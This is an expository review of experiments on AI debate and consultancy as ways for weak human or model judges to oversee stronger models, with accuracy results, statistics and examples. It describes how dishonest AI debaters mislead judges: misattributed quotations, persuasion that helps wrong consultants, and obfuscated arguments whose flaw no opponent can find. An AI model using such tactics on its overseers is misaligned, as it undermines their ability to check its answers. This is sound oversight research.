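People scored 60% and the model 48% when they saw only the question and options, so consultancy was hardly better than guessing for the model. Human judges did equally well whether they could question the debaters between rounds or only read a finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to gain from steering a debate towards whatever they were unsure of. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than in 2023. Judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

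Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making debaters more persuasive. For each turn, they had a debater write several versions of its argument, usually up to 16. A second model, which like the judge had no access to the story, estimated how likely each version was to convince a judge, and the version with the highest estimate went into the debate. This selection did not use the correct answer, so it might have helped debaters defending wrong answers as much as those defending right ones.

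They ran a tournament of 20 debaters made from four language models with different amounts of selection. Each debater argued both sides, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and the results gave it an Elo rating of the kind used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The researchers then calculated separate ratings for arguing the right answer and arguing the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive with the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the debaters who were more persuasive overall. When two copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was more accurate if the model was more persuasive.

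For consultants, however, selection lowered the judge's accuracy, because it helped those defending the wrong answer more than those defending the right one. The researchers think this is because RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending incorrect ones. If so, a lay user with one chatbot has some reason to worry as chatbots become more persuasive, while a judge with two evenly matched chatbots may benefit.

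The evidence for this from human judges is weaker. People were less accurate when they judged debates between weaker models, as the tournament would predict. But two of these models produced very similar results despite very different ratings, which suggests that different things persuade people and models. Choosing the best of 16 drafts is also mild optimisation compared with training a model to win. Khan and colleagues describe their result as only weak evidence that debate would favour the truth if both sides argued as well as possible.

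### Better arguers or better quotations

The judges may have recognised the better arguer, as Goldman thinks a novice sometimes can, or they may have relied on the highlighted quotations. These are exoteric in his sense because a judge who can't see the rest of the story can still see that a quoted sentence is in it, and can usually understand it.

Several findings support the second explanation. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, excerpts raised accuracy, and adding arguments did not raise it further. Khan and colleagues tried removing either the quotations or the arguments, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone, which made it easier for the side with the wrong answer to lie. They did not repeat this test with people, but 13 of the 16 human judges who replied to a survey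 said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations badly.

The amount of quoted text can't be the whole explanation, though. The human consultants of 2023 quoted more new text per round than two debaters did together, and revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates, but their judges still did worse. A consultant with the wrong answer can quote the story accurately and at length while leaving out the passage that matters, whereas in a debate the opponent will look for that passage.

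It is less clear how much the opponent's replies add. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a capable opponent fails to refute it, which would let debaters quote less of the text. The judge in the Pashkov debate relied partly on this reasoning, noting that the second debater had contested none of the first one's evidence. But a debater can also fail to refute a false claim. When judges went wrong after a debate, the debater with the right answer had failed to respond properly to the other side in 21% of cases in the 2023 study and 26% in the 2024 one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were as accurate after one turn, when neither side could reply to the other, as after two. Knowing that a rival will present the other side may change what a debater writes, even if the two never respond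 to each other.

On balance, the evidence suggests that quotations from the text help judges more than recognising the better arguer does. The opponent seems to help mainly by finding quotations that the other side leaves out. The most direct test would be to have people judge the arguments without quotations, but none of the studies did this.

Levy's claim that smooth debaters outshine genuine experts therefore still largely holds. Experienced student debaters persuaded judges of a falsehood 40% of the time when nobody opposed them, and arguments without quotations favoured the side that was lying. But the experiments do show that polish matters less when an equally skilled opponent can quote from a text that both sides accept. Michael and colleagues blamed rhetoric and style for only 8% of the wrong verdicts in debates, or about two debates. The patient with two chatbots could therefore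 ask each to quote the leaflet or the prescribing guidelines against the other, and check that the quotations are genuine.

Even genuine quotations can mislead. One debate that Khan and colleagues reprint is about a story in which two aliens on Earth explain their work to each other. One is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars, and the other, Paul, is researching human flesh for a meat company. The debater with the wrong answer quoted the tourism speech accurately but attributed it to Paul. The highlighting showed that the words were in the story but not who spoke them, and the judge narrowly chose the wrong answer. The debater with the right answer never quoted the story's next line, in which Paul complains that such conflicts spoil good meat, though it would have largely settled the matter.

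### An information gap only

One objection is that the judges in these experiments were about as clever as the debaters. The difference between them was an information gap, because the debaters had seen material the judges had not. Future overseers may also face a skill gap, where the AI is better at reasoning about material that both can see. A judge who reads about the invoice in the stolen car understands at once why it matters, but a patient may read the decisive line of a pharmacology paper without understanding its importance.

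Khan and colleagues accept this and list it first among their limitations. They chose hidden stories partly because alternatives had failed. For example, debates between stronger debaters did not help weaker judges answer exam questions. Hiding the story also forces the judge to use the debate, which a judge who knows something about the subject can ignore. And models often gave in when they had to defend a wrong answer on other subjects, while a long story usually contains something to quote for either side. These are good reasons to begin with stories, but they also mean that the researchers picked a setting that suits debate.

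They expect practical versions of debate to depend on some equivalent of the quotations, such as trusted sources, experimental data or, in mathematics, simulators. They also acknowledge that a model may know things it can't easily cite. Michael and colleagues raise the same problem, giving the example of an expert's intuition, which is built up from many cases and might have no short justification that a debater could show a judge. They are more hopeful about the size of the information gap, because their judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing a few per cent of each story. This suggests that debate might also work for bodies of knowledge too large for a judge to read, though the judge would still need to understand the few passages that decide the question.

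## Judges who can see the evidence but cannot follow it

Some of the earliest debate experiments with people used problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky questions. One problem asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. A judge who gets this wrong has all the information she needs but doesn't see which facts matter, and a skilled debater can make the bubble sound important.

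Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran these experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 and describe them in *Writeup*. They also tried hidden texts, but settled on physics partly because it forced judges to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts. They compared supervising a very capable AI to hiring a physicist and paying her according to how good her answers look to a layperson, which would reward lazy and incorrect answers. Hidden texts leave out the skill gap between the physicist and the layperson, because judges can understand the decisive sentence once they see it.

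Later researchers have created such a skill gap by using weaker language models as judges or by recruiting people who lack a particular skill.

### Weaker models as judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which language models filled every role, including that of judge. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. The researchers turned nine collections of questions into choices between a right and a wrong answer. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

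Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Consultancy is easy to beat because half of the consultants argued for a wrong answer, so Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. When an article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all but the weakest, although they all did better still when they could read the article themselves. On text questions where nothing was hidden, the results were mixed.

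| Judge (all models) | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think the two judges in the middle provide the fairest test, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. If so, debate has a small benefit or none when the judge can already see everything. They suspect this is partly because the judges were trained to answer questions, not to assess debates. Three rounds of debate were no better than one. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts when there was a hidden article, as Khan and colleagues had found, but made little difference when there wasn't.

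In these comparisons, as in those with hidden stories, the researchers assigned each consultant an answer to defend. A chatbot that a patient consults normally gives whichever answer it favours. Kenton and colleagues approximated this with "open consultancy", by looking only at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen anyway. On text questions with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges were about as easily convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. In "open debate", a second model argued against the first one's choice. Judges then caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

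Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the verdicts are for. A judge who always agreed with this consultant would be right 84% of the time, with a false positive rate of 100%. A lay user might settle for that, though she would have no warning about the 16% of answers that are wrong. An overseer has more to lose, because approving a model's mistakes trains it to repeat them.

### People who could not program

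A group at New York University tried to create a skill gap between models and people. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people who could not program judged claims about code. They saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. Either two models argued, one for each output, or a single model argued for an output chosen at random. The judges could question the models and search the web.

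In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo argued about fairly easy functions. Judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and all 10 consultancies. Both mistakes were about the same function, which looks like a routine for converting a number to another base but subtracts where it should divide. For the second pilot, the researchers chose harder functions and switched to Claude 3 Opus. Judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies. Each pilot used only four questions, too few to tell which procedure is better.

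The researchers needed consultants who could fool the judges, since otherwise debate had nothing to improve on, but the models were bad at lying. One consultant had to argue that a function counting the sentences that begin with "I" would find one in "Hello world". When the judge pressed for a justification, the consultant appealed to the function's "metaphorical analysis of sentence beginnings". Another consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions contained any hint of misleading someone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the right answer. It was more willing to defend wrong answers on harder questions, but it also made more mistakes when defending right answers to them. The researchers dropped the project for these reasons, but they did not count the result against debate, because the experiment had never produced the persuasive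 liars it was meant to test.

The judges' comments show how people cope with an argument they can't fully follow. One worked through the computation step by step. Others looked for contradictions and evasions, much as Goldman's novice would. One believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge put the question. The consultant was right, but a competent liar could have been just as consistent. In principle, a liar could have invented its own coherent rules for Python. A web search should have exposed such rules, but the judges rarely searched, and some who did typed in a variable name, which means nothing outside its function.

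### Critics who say what they believe

A model's reluctance to lie matters less in experiments that don't require any model to lie. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model write its own answer to a problem and defend it, while a critic, a copy of the same model, decided whether to agree. The judges, which were weaker models, saw the problem and the answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles about patterns in grids. For comparison, judges also gave verdicts after open consultancy, which has no critic.

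Elasky and colleagues scored the verdicts in a way that penalises a judge for approving everything. Let P be the share of the judge's "wrong" verdicts that are justified, and R the share of wrong answers that the judge catches. These combine into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A second F1 does the same for right answers, and the final score is the average of the two. The table shows how many points the critic added to the final score.

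| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone, debater and judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |

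Three of the five judges gained. In the pairs that gained, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected almost no more correct answers than before. Gemini 3 Flash gained despite a wide gap in ability, as it could solve only an eighth of the logic puzzles itself. The size of the gain depended on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-35B fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

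According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's objections. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) mention only the critic's ability when they summarise this result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, but the judge's behaviour seems to matter too. In a review of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it tended to summarise what the critic had written instead of testing it. The study by Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effects of the two conditions, because both held in three pairs and both failed in the other two. With only five pairs, it also can't rule out that the more capable models simply did better.

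*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plainer account of the same work by Elasky and colleagues, describes a success and a failure. In the successful debate, a program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) of n points whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The program rejected a request only if the total was less than n, but the critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three points, for instance, the smallest total is 5, from one subtree of size 3 and two of size 1, yet the program would accept a request for 3. The judge had approved the program after trying the sample cases without the critic, but rejected it after trying this case with the critic's help.

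In the failure, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for an input of 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied that the program treated 0 as a special case, though it could have seen in the code that the program did not.

The successful objection gave the judge something it could check without solving the whole problem. In Goldman's terms, it replaced an esoteric question with an exoteric one. A critic could do the same for the patient by pointing to a line in the leaflet.

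Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals had no measurable benefit beyond the critic's first message. Rebuttals may matter more when the verdicts are used in training. In that setting, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that an extra round could compensate for a weaker judge.

### Consultants who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, suspect that adversarial debate is too demanding for a weak judge. They tested an alternative, again with models as judges, on 620 cases in which two stronger models disagreed about an expert-level question and one of them was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In "disagreement resolution", the two models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer.

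Judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% of the time after debate. Since one debater was right in each debate, a coin toss would have been right 50% of the time. Even when judges read two separate explanations, by models that had not seen each other's arguments, they were right 57.0% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues tested three judges with the same pair of consultants. The weakest judge did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the two stronger judges did 2.8 and 3.7 points worse. The researchers think stronger judges can learn something from the conflict in a debate, while weaker judges can't follow it.

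But disagreement resolution left the judges with little to decide. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on the consultants. A judge who always believed the better consultant in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the judges achieved. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest, and warn that the consultants may agree on a wrong answer. When two chatbots agree because one has persuaded the other, a lay user does not have two independent opinions.

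AI judges may also be a poor guide to how human judges perform, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In OpenAI's physics debates, both debaters and judges were people. At first the debaters wrote freely, and even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. Debaters with the wrong answer dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points, a problem that better checking by the judge would not solve. Barnes and colleagues therefore made debaters break their arguments into a few short claims. An objection to one claim became the subject of the next round, until the dispute was narrow enough for the judge to settle.

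This works only if the honest debater knows which claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often construct an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that even an honest and capable opponent cannot find.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether it has smaller factors. The honest debater uses a standard test, which can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would need to know something about where the factors lie. Finding the factors of such numbers is so hard that a widely used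 form of encryption relies on the difficulty. If he guesses, his opponent can divide that range in two as well. After many divisions, almost any small claim that the judge might check is true. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof must contain an error somewhere, which is the same complaint the honest debater has about his argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that a search for factors is a suspicious way to argue. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. To construct one, a debater picks a claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He then supports it with more claims of the same kind. The resulting argument is plausible but contains an error, and even he doesn't know where it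 is. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could do this for every physics question they had been studying, though they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

Judges can't identify a dishonest argument by its length, because honest arguments can be long too. When researchers began to write out honest arguments in steps that a layperson could check, they had about 30 claims before they were halfway through. Experts usually reach their conclusions by a shorter route, using concepts the layperson lacks and a feel for which approaches tend to work. An expert may therefore sense that an opponent has set up the problem badly but be unable to show the judge why.

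This undermines the inference that Goldman's novice draws from an argument that nobody has rebutted. The weight of that evidence depends on the ratio

P(no flaw found | sound argument) / P(no flaw found | flawed argument).

Suppose the opponent never claims to find a flaw in a sound argument. If he would find a real flaw nine times out of ten, his failure to find one is 10 times as likely when the argument is sound as when it is flawed (1/0.1), which is strong evidence that it is sound. If he would find a real flaw only one time in twenty, his failure is about 1.05 times as likely (1/0.95), which is almost no evidence. The layperson doesn't know the subject well enough to tell which case applies. Matching the debaters' abilities doesn't help, because two equally skilled debaters may both be unable to find the flaw.

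*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks an estimate it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They break down that claim in the same way until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gains by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In the factoring example, the estimator can give each claim a small chance of being false, and the prover, which doesn't know where the factors are either, can't predict the errors any better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average gains in this way without needing vastly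 more computation. To win, however, an honest prover must know the answers to its own smaller claims, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of those claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, for example, the majority survives even if up to a sixth of all the studies turn out to be badly flawed. A true argument that lacks this stability loses, because the procedure can't distinguish it from a false one.

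A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem. Barnes had earlier commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the work. She was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it solved her original examples, where the difficulty was telling long honest arguments from dishonest ones, not just rejecting both. Irving told another reader that the method also requires the estimator to know whatever the prover knows. Two copies of the same model could meet that condition, but a weaker model checking a stronger one might not.

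## Members of the public judging debates about science

Judges of hidden stories, like Goldman's novice, start with no opinion they can use, but people who ask a chatbot about their health often already have an opinion, and it may be wrong. The patient may have taken the painkiller for years and think it harmless, so an answer that agrees with her will seem better than it is. Two research groups have studied people with existing opinions by asking members of the public what they believed about a scientific claim, letting AI models argue about it, and then asking again.

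### Ten little-known topics

Carro, Mester and colleagues published the more recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in October 2026. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the answers of 507. They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets, quantum computers and images of black holes, and wrote ten narrower questions about each. A participant in the basic experiment dealt with only one question, as follows:

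1. She chooses between two general statements, for example that humans have built aircraft that fly faster than sound, or that they have not managed to do so reliably.
2. She chooses between two specific statements and gives her confidence from 0 to 100. One is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other is that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up on the idea.
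3. She reads a three-round debate about the specific statements, or spends three rounds questioning a consultant who defends one of them.
4. She chooses between the specific statements again and gives her confidence.

Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Participants had to promise not to look anything up, and unlike judges of debates about hidden stories, they had no verified quotations. They had to rely on the arguments and what they already knew.

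The debaters also had to stay consistent with the general statements, so the one defending the research story had to deny that supersonic airliners existed. In the debate that Carro and colleagues print, the first debater points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Anyone who remembers Concorde knows this is false. A liar free to choose would probably have picked a falsehood that was harder to spot.

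### How much the debates helped

| Procedure | General belief at the start | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Right | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | Wrong | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | Right | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | Wrong | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

A final accuracy of 57.6% looks poor beside the 84% and 88% that judges reached on hidden stories. Part of the reason is that Carro and colleagues deliberately balanced the sample, so that about half the judges started out with the wrong general belief. If four in five had started with the right one, the same two success rates would have given an overall accuracy of 65%. But a coin would score 50%, and 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better. The 95% confidence interval is roughly

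0.576 ± 1.96 × √(0.576 × 0.424 / 92) = 0.576 ± 0.101,

or 47.5% to 67.7%, which includes chance.

The improvement is nevertheless statistically significant, because the test counts only people who changed their answers. Nineteen went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. After Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran, the p-value was 0.028.

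Among debate judges, 35% of those who were wrong at first switched answers, compared with 11% of those who were right. Among people with a consultant, 41% of those who were wrong at first switched, and 44% of those who were right. The consultant talked people out of right answers about as often as wrong ones, so its success in persuading someone was no evidence that its answer was true.

The 16-point improvement probably overstates how much debate helped, though, because these 92 people happened to start at 41%, while every other group started between 50% and 52%. Two of those other groups also read a debate and answered alone before a discussion. Among the 324 people in all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The interval for that final figure runs from about 53% to 64%, which excludes chance. Ten points is therefore a better estimate of what the debates added, a modest gain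 from reading a direct refutation of the claim that nobody has ever confirmed an exoplanet.

The comparison with consultancy is less certain. Debate judges finished 9 points ahead, but the interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 24. The consultancy group also started with an advantage, because more of its members held the right general belief.

The statements themselves may have caused some of the errors. Carro and colleagues wrote them from sources such as NASA but did not have experts check them. One supposedly true statement is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which a well-informed participant could reasonably dispute.

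Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but the change was not significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because this group's final accuracy was about the same as that of the group that answered the question it had read about. But the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to 13 points, so the benefit might have carried over fully or not at all.

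### Confidence as a filter

An overseer could use only the verdicts of judges who were confident after a debate. Carro and colleagues tested this filter. Without it, 61.3% of the verdicts in their pooled sample were right. Accuracy rose to 74% among judges who gave a confidence of at least 75, and to 75% among those who gave at least 85, but only 28% of the verdicts met the higher threshold.

A company with thousands of answers to rate may be able to discard 72% of the verdicts. The patient has only one question, and if she is unsure after reading both sides, all she learns from the filter is that she should ask someone else. Even the most confident judges were wrong a quarter of the time, whereas confident judges of Khan and colleagues' hidden-story debates were wrong on only 6% of questions.

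The filter also depends on how people became confident. Average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after a debate, and from 57 to 73 after a consultancy, even though the consultancy had not improved accuracy. A user who feels surer after a long conversation with a single chatbot may be no more likely to be right.

### Discussing and voting

Other participants read the debate, gave their own verdicts, and then discussed the question in groups of two to four. Each group talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes, while one of the researchers encouraged everyone to contribute. Participants' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion, but the discussion raised their confidence from 66 to 71.

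In another variant, one person discussed the question with two AI models that defended opposite answers. The person did not know who or what the models were. Accuracy went from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion. None of these changes was significant, but confidence rose from 63 to 76 over the session.

Voting did better. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the participants who had read the same debates into 72 groups of three and counted their existing answers as votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by the judges' confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The difference after the debate is only two groups out of 72, which is too small to conclude that weighting helped.

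Much of the rise from 45.8% to 65.3% comes from the debate, not the vote. If three judges make independent errors and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.586, the pooled accuracy of people judging alone after a debate, this gives 62.8%, almost exactly what the simple vote achieved. A vote of three therefore adds about four points at this level of accuracy. It would reduce accuracy if p were below a half, and larger groups would magnify the effect in either direction.

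The make-up of a group mattered far more. With weighted votes, groups in which most members began with the right general belief were right 86% of the time after the debate, compared with 44% for the other groups. This is a problem for the proposal to use juries as a defence against AI systems that learn to exploit a judge's errors. A jury helps when its members make different mistakes, but many of them share popular misconceptions.

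### COVID-19 and climate claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose topics on which people already had strong opinions. They surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the rest were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital, and another was that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as those with symptoms.

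GPT-4o argued over three rounds, either as one consultant or as two debaters. Rahman and colleagues gave it web sources for both sides, including unreliable ones found by searching for misinformation, so a debater defending a false claim could cite a real page that supported it. Unlike the judges in the hidden-story debates, these judges also had to decide which sources to believe, which is much of what makes medical advice on the web hard to assess.

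Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates about COVID-19. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics. Rahman and colleagues suggest that mainstream judges may benefit more from hearing competing evidence. But their test of whether the advantage differed between the groups gave p = 0.13, so the difference may be due to chance.

The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also reports human judgements of climate claims. Debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10% across the two subjects.

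Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the judge gives to an outcome and o is 1 if the outcome is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. With debate, the average score improved from 0.272 to 0.231. With consultancy, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335. Before hearing any arguments, then, judges would have done better to admit that they had no idea. After a debate they were slightly better than that, and after a consultancy much worse.

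The comparison with consultancy is weaker because the debate judges were a select group with practice at the task. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their Brier scores before the debates were no better than those before the consultancies, which suggests that they didn't know more about the claims, but they may still have been better at weighing arguments.

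### Comparing the two studies

| | Carro and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Little-known science and technology | COVID-19 and climate change |
| Judges | Different people for debate and consultancy, one question each | 68 people for COVID-19 consultancies, 51 of them again for debates, several claims each |
| AI that argued | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4o |
| Evidence offered | What the model knew | Reliable and unreliable web sources |
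| Accuracy after debate | 57.6% | 70.1% (COVID-19) |
| Debate's lead over consultancy | 9 points | 4 to 10% |

Neither study gives good evidence that debate helps people more or less depending on whether they started with the right belief. In the study by Carro and colleagues, accuracy was 24 points higher after a debate than before it among people who started with the wrong belief, and 9 points higher among the rest. In the second study the sceptics gained least, but there the gain was measured against consultancy. Measured that way, debate's lead in the first study was 12 points for people who began with the right belief and 10 for people who began with the wrong one.

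The two studies also define a wrong belief differently. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably answer a question about banning them incorrectly, and only 20% of debate judges with such a belief chose the right answer at the start. A vaccine sceptic has no particular reason to be wrong about whether men produce more antibodies than women, another of the COVID-19 claims. With a consultant, sceptics were slightly more accurate than mainstream judges, though the difference was not significant. Rahman and colleagues therefore show that debate can work with judges who distrust official science. Carro and colleagues come closer to testing whether it corrects a specific mistake, but they chose topics that few people care about. Neither study isolates the harder case of a judge who is wrong about the claim under debate and strongly attached to that belief.

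Neither study includes debates in which both sides are wrong, as a patient's two chatbots may be. Elasky and Nakasako came across this situation with a model as judge, when two debaters each proposed a wrong solution. The judge was right in 62% of such cases after consultancy but only 11% after debate. They think that when two confident debaters answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right. People might well do the same, especially if they have learned to expect one side to be truthful.

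### Model judges in place of people

Carro and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models as judges and collected more than 75,000 verdicts. Most of the models already had the factual knowledge, so to create some judges that were wrong, they put a right or wrong general belief into each model's instructions. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate for the five commercial models.

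| Judge | No belief assigned | Right or wrong belief assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |

The paper's title slightly oversimplifies the results. With assigned beliefs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7 and 10 points, much like the pooled human judges, but the other three models hardly changed. None of the three small open models improved significantly, and one of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48% when it had no assigned belief.

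Claude Sonnet 4, the model Carro and colleagues studied most closely, responded differently from people. After a debate, copies with the right belief became slightly more accurate, from 91% to 93%, but copies with the wrong belief fell from 13% to 8%, whereas human judges with the wrong belief had improved from 20% to 44%. Consultancy made copies with the right belief less accurate and copies with the wrong belief more accurate, as if the model tended to agree with whichever consultant it heard. The model's confidence fell after every procedure, even when its accuracy rose, while people's confidence tended to rise whether or not they had learned anything. A confidence threshold that works for one kind of judge may therefore fail for the other.

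These copies may have been role-playing. Their instructions were to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model might treat the two as conflicting. A model that keeps denying that exoplanets exist may just be following the first instruction.

Groups of models had trouble with discussion too. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, the group's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When they were allowed to disagree, a copy that was the only one with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a copy that was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Panels that mixed different models and personas reversed this pattern. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The researchers varied models and personas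 together, so they can't tell which of the two helped.

In artificial sandwiching and many debate experiments, a weaker model stands in for a layperson. If the model can already answer the question correctly, debate can barely improve its answer, and a null result doesn't show whether debate would help people who don't know the answer. Instructing the model to hold a false belief avoids this problem, but the experiment may then measure how well the model follows instructions.

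Rahman and colleagues made a more direct check by giving models the same claims and arguments that their human judges had seen. In debates, GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time and people 70.1%, which makes the model look like an excellent substitute. Yet model and human reached the same verdict in only 67.9% of cases. Two judges with these accuracies and completely unrelated errors would agree in

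0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302 = 0.58,

or 58% of cases, so most of the model's mistakes were not the ones that people made.

Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the age, politics, religion and COVID-19 beliefs of the individual participants it was imitating. Its accuracy after debates rose to between 77% and 79%, depending on whether the debaters also knew the persona, but its agreement with the real participants was 66.1%, no higher than before. An AI system trained to persuade such a judge would learn what works on GPT-4o, which may be quite different from what works on the public.

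## Training a model to win the judge's approval

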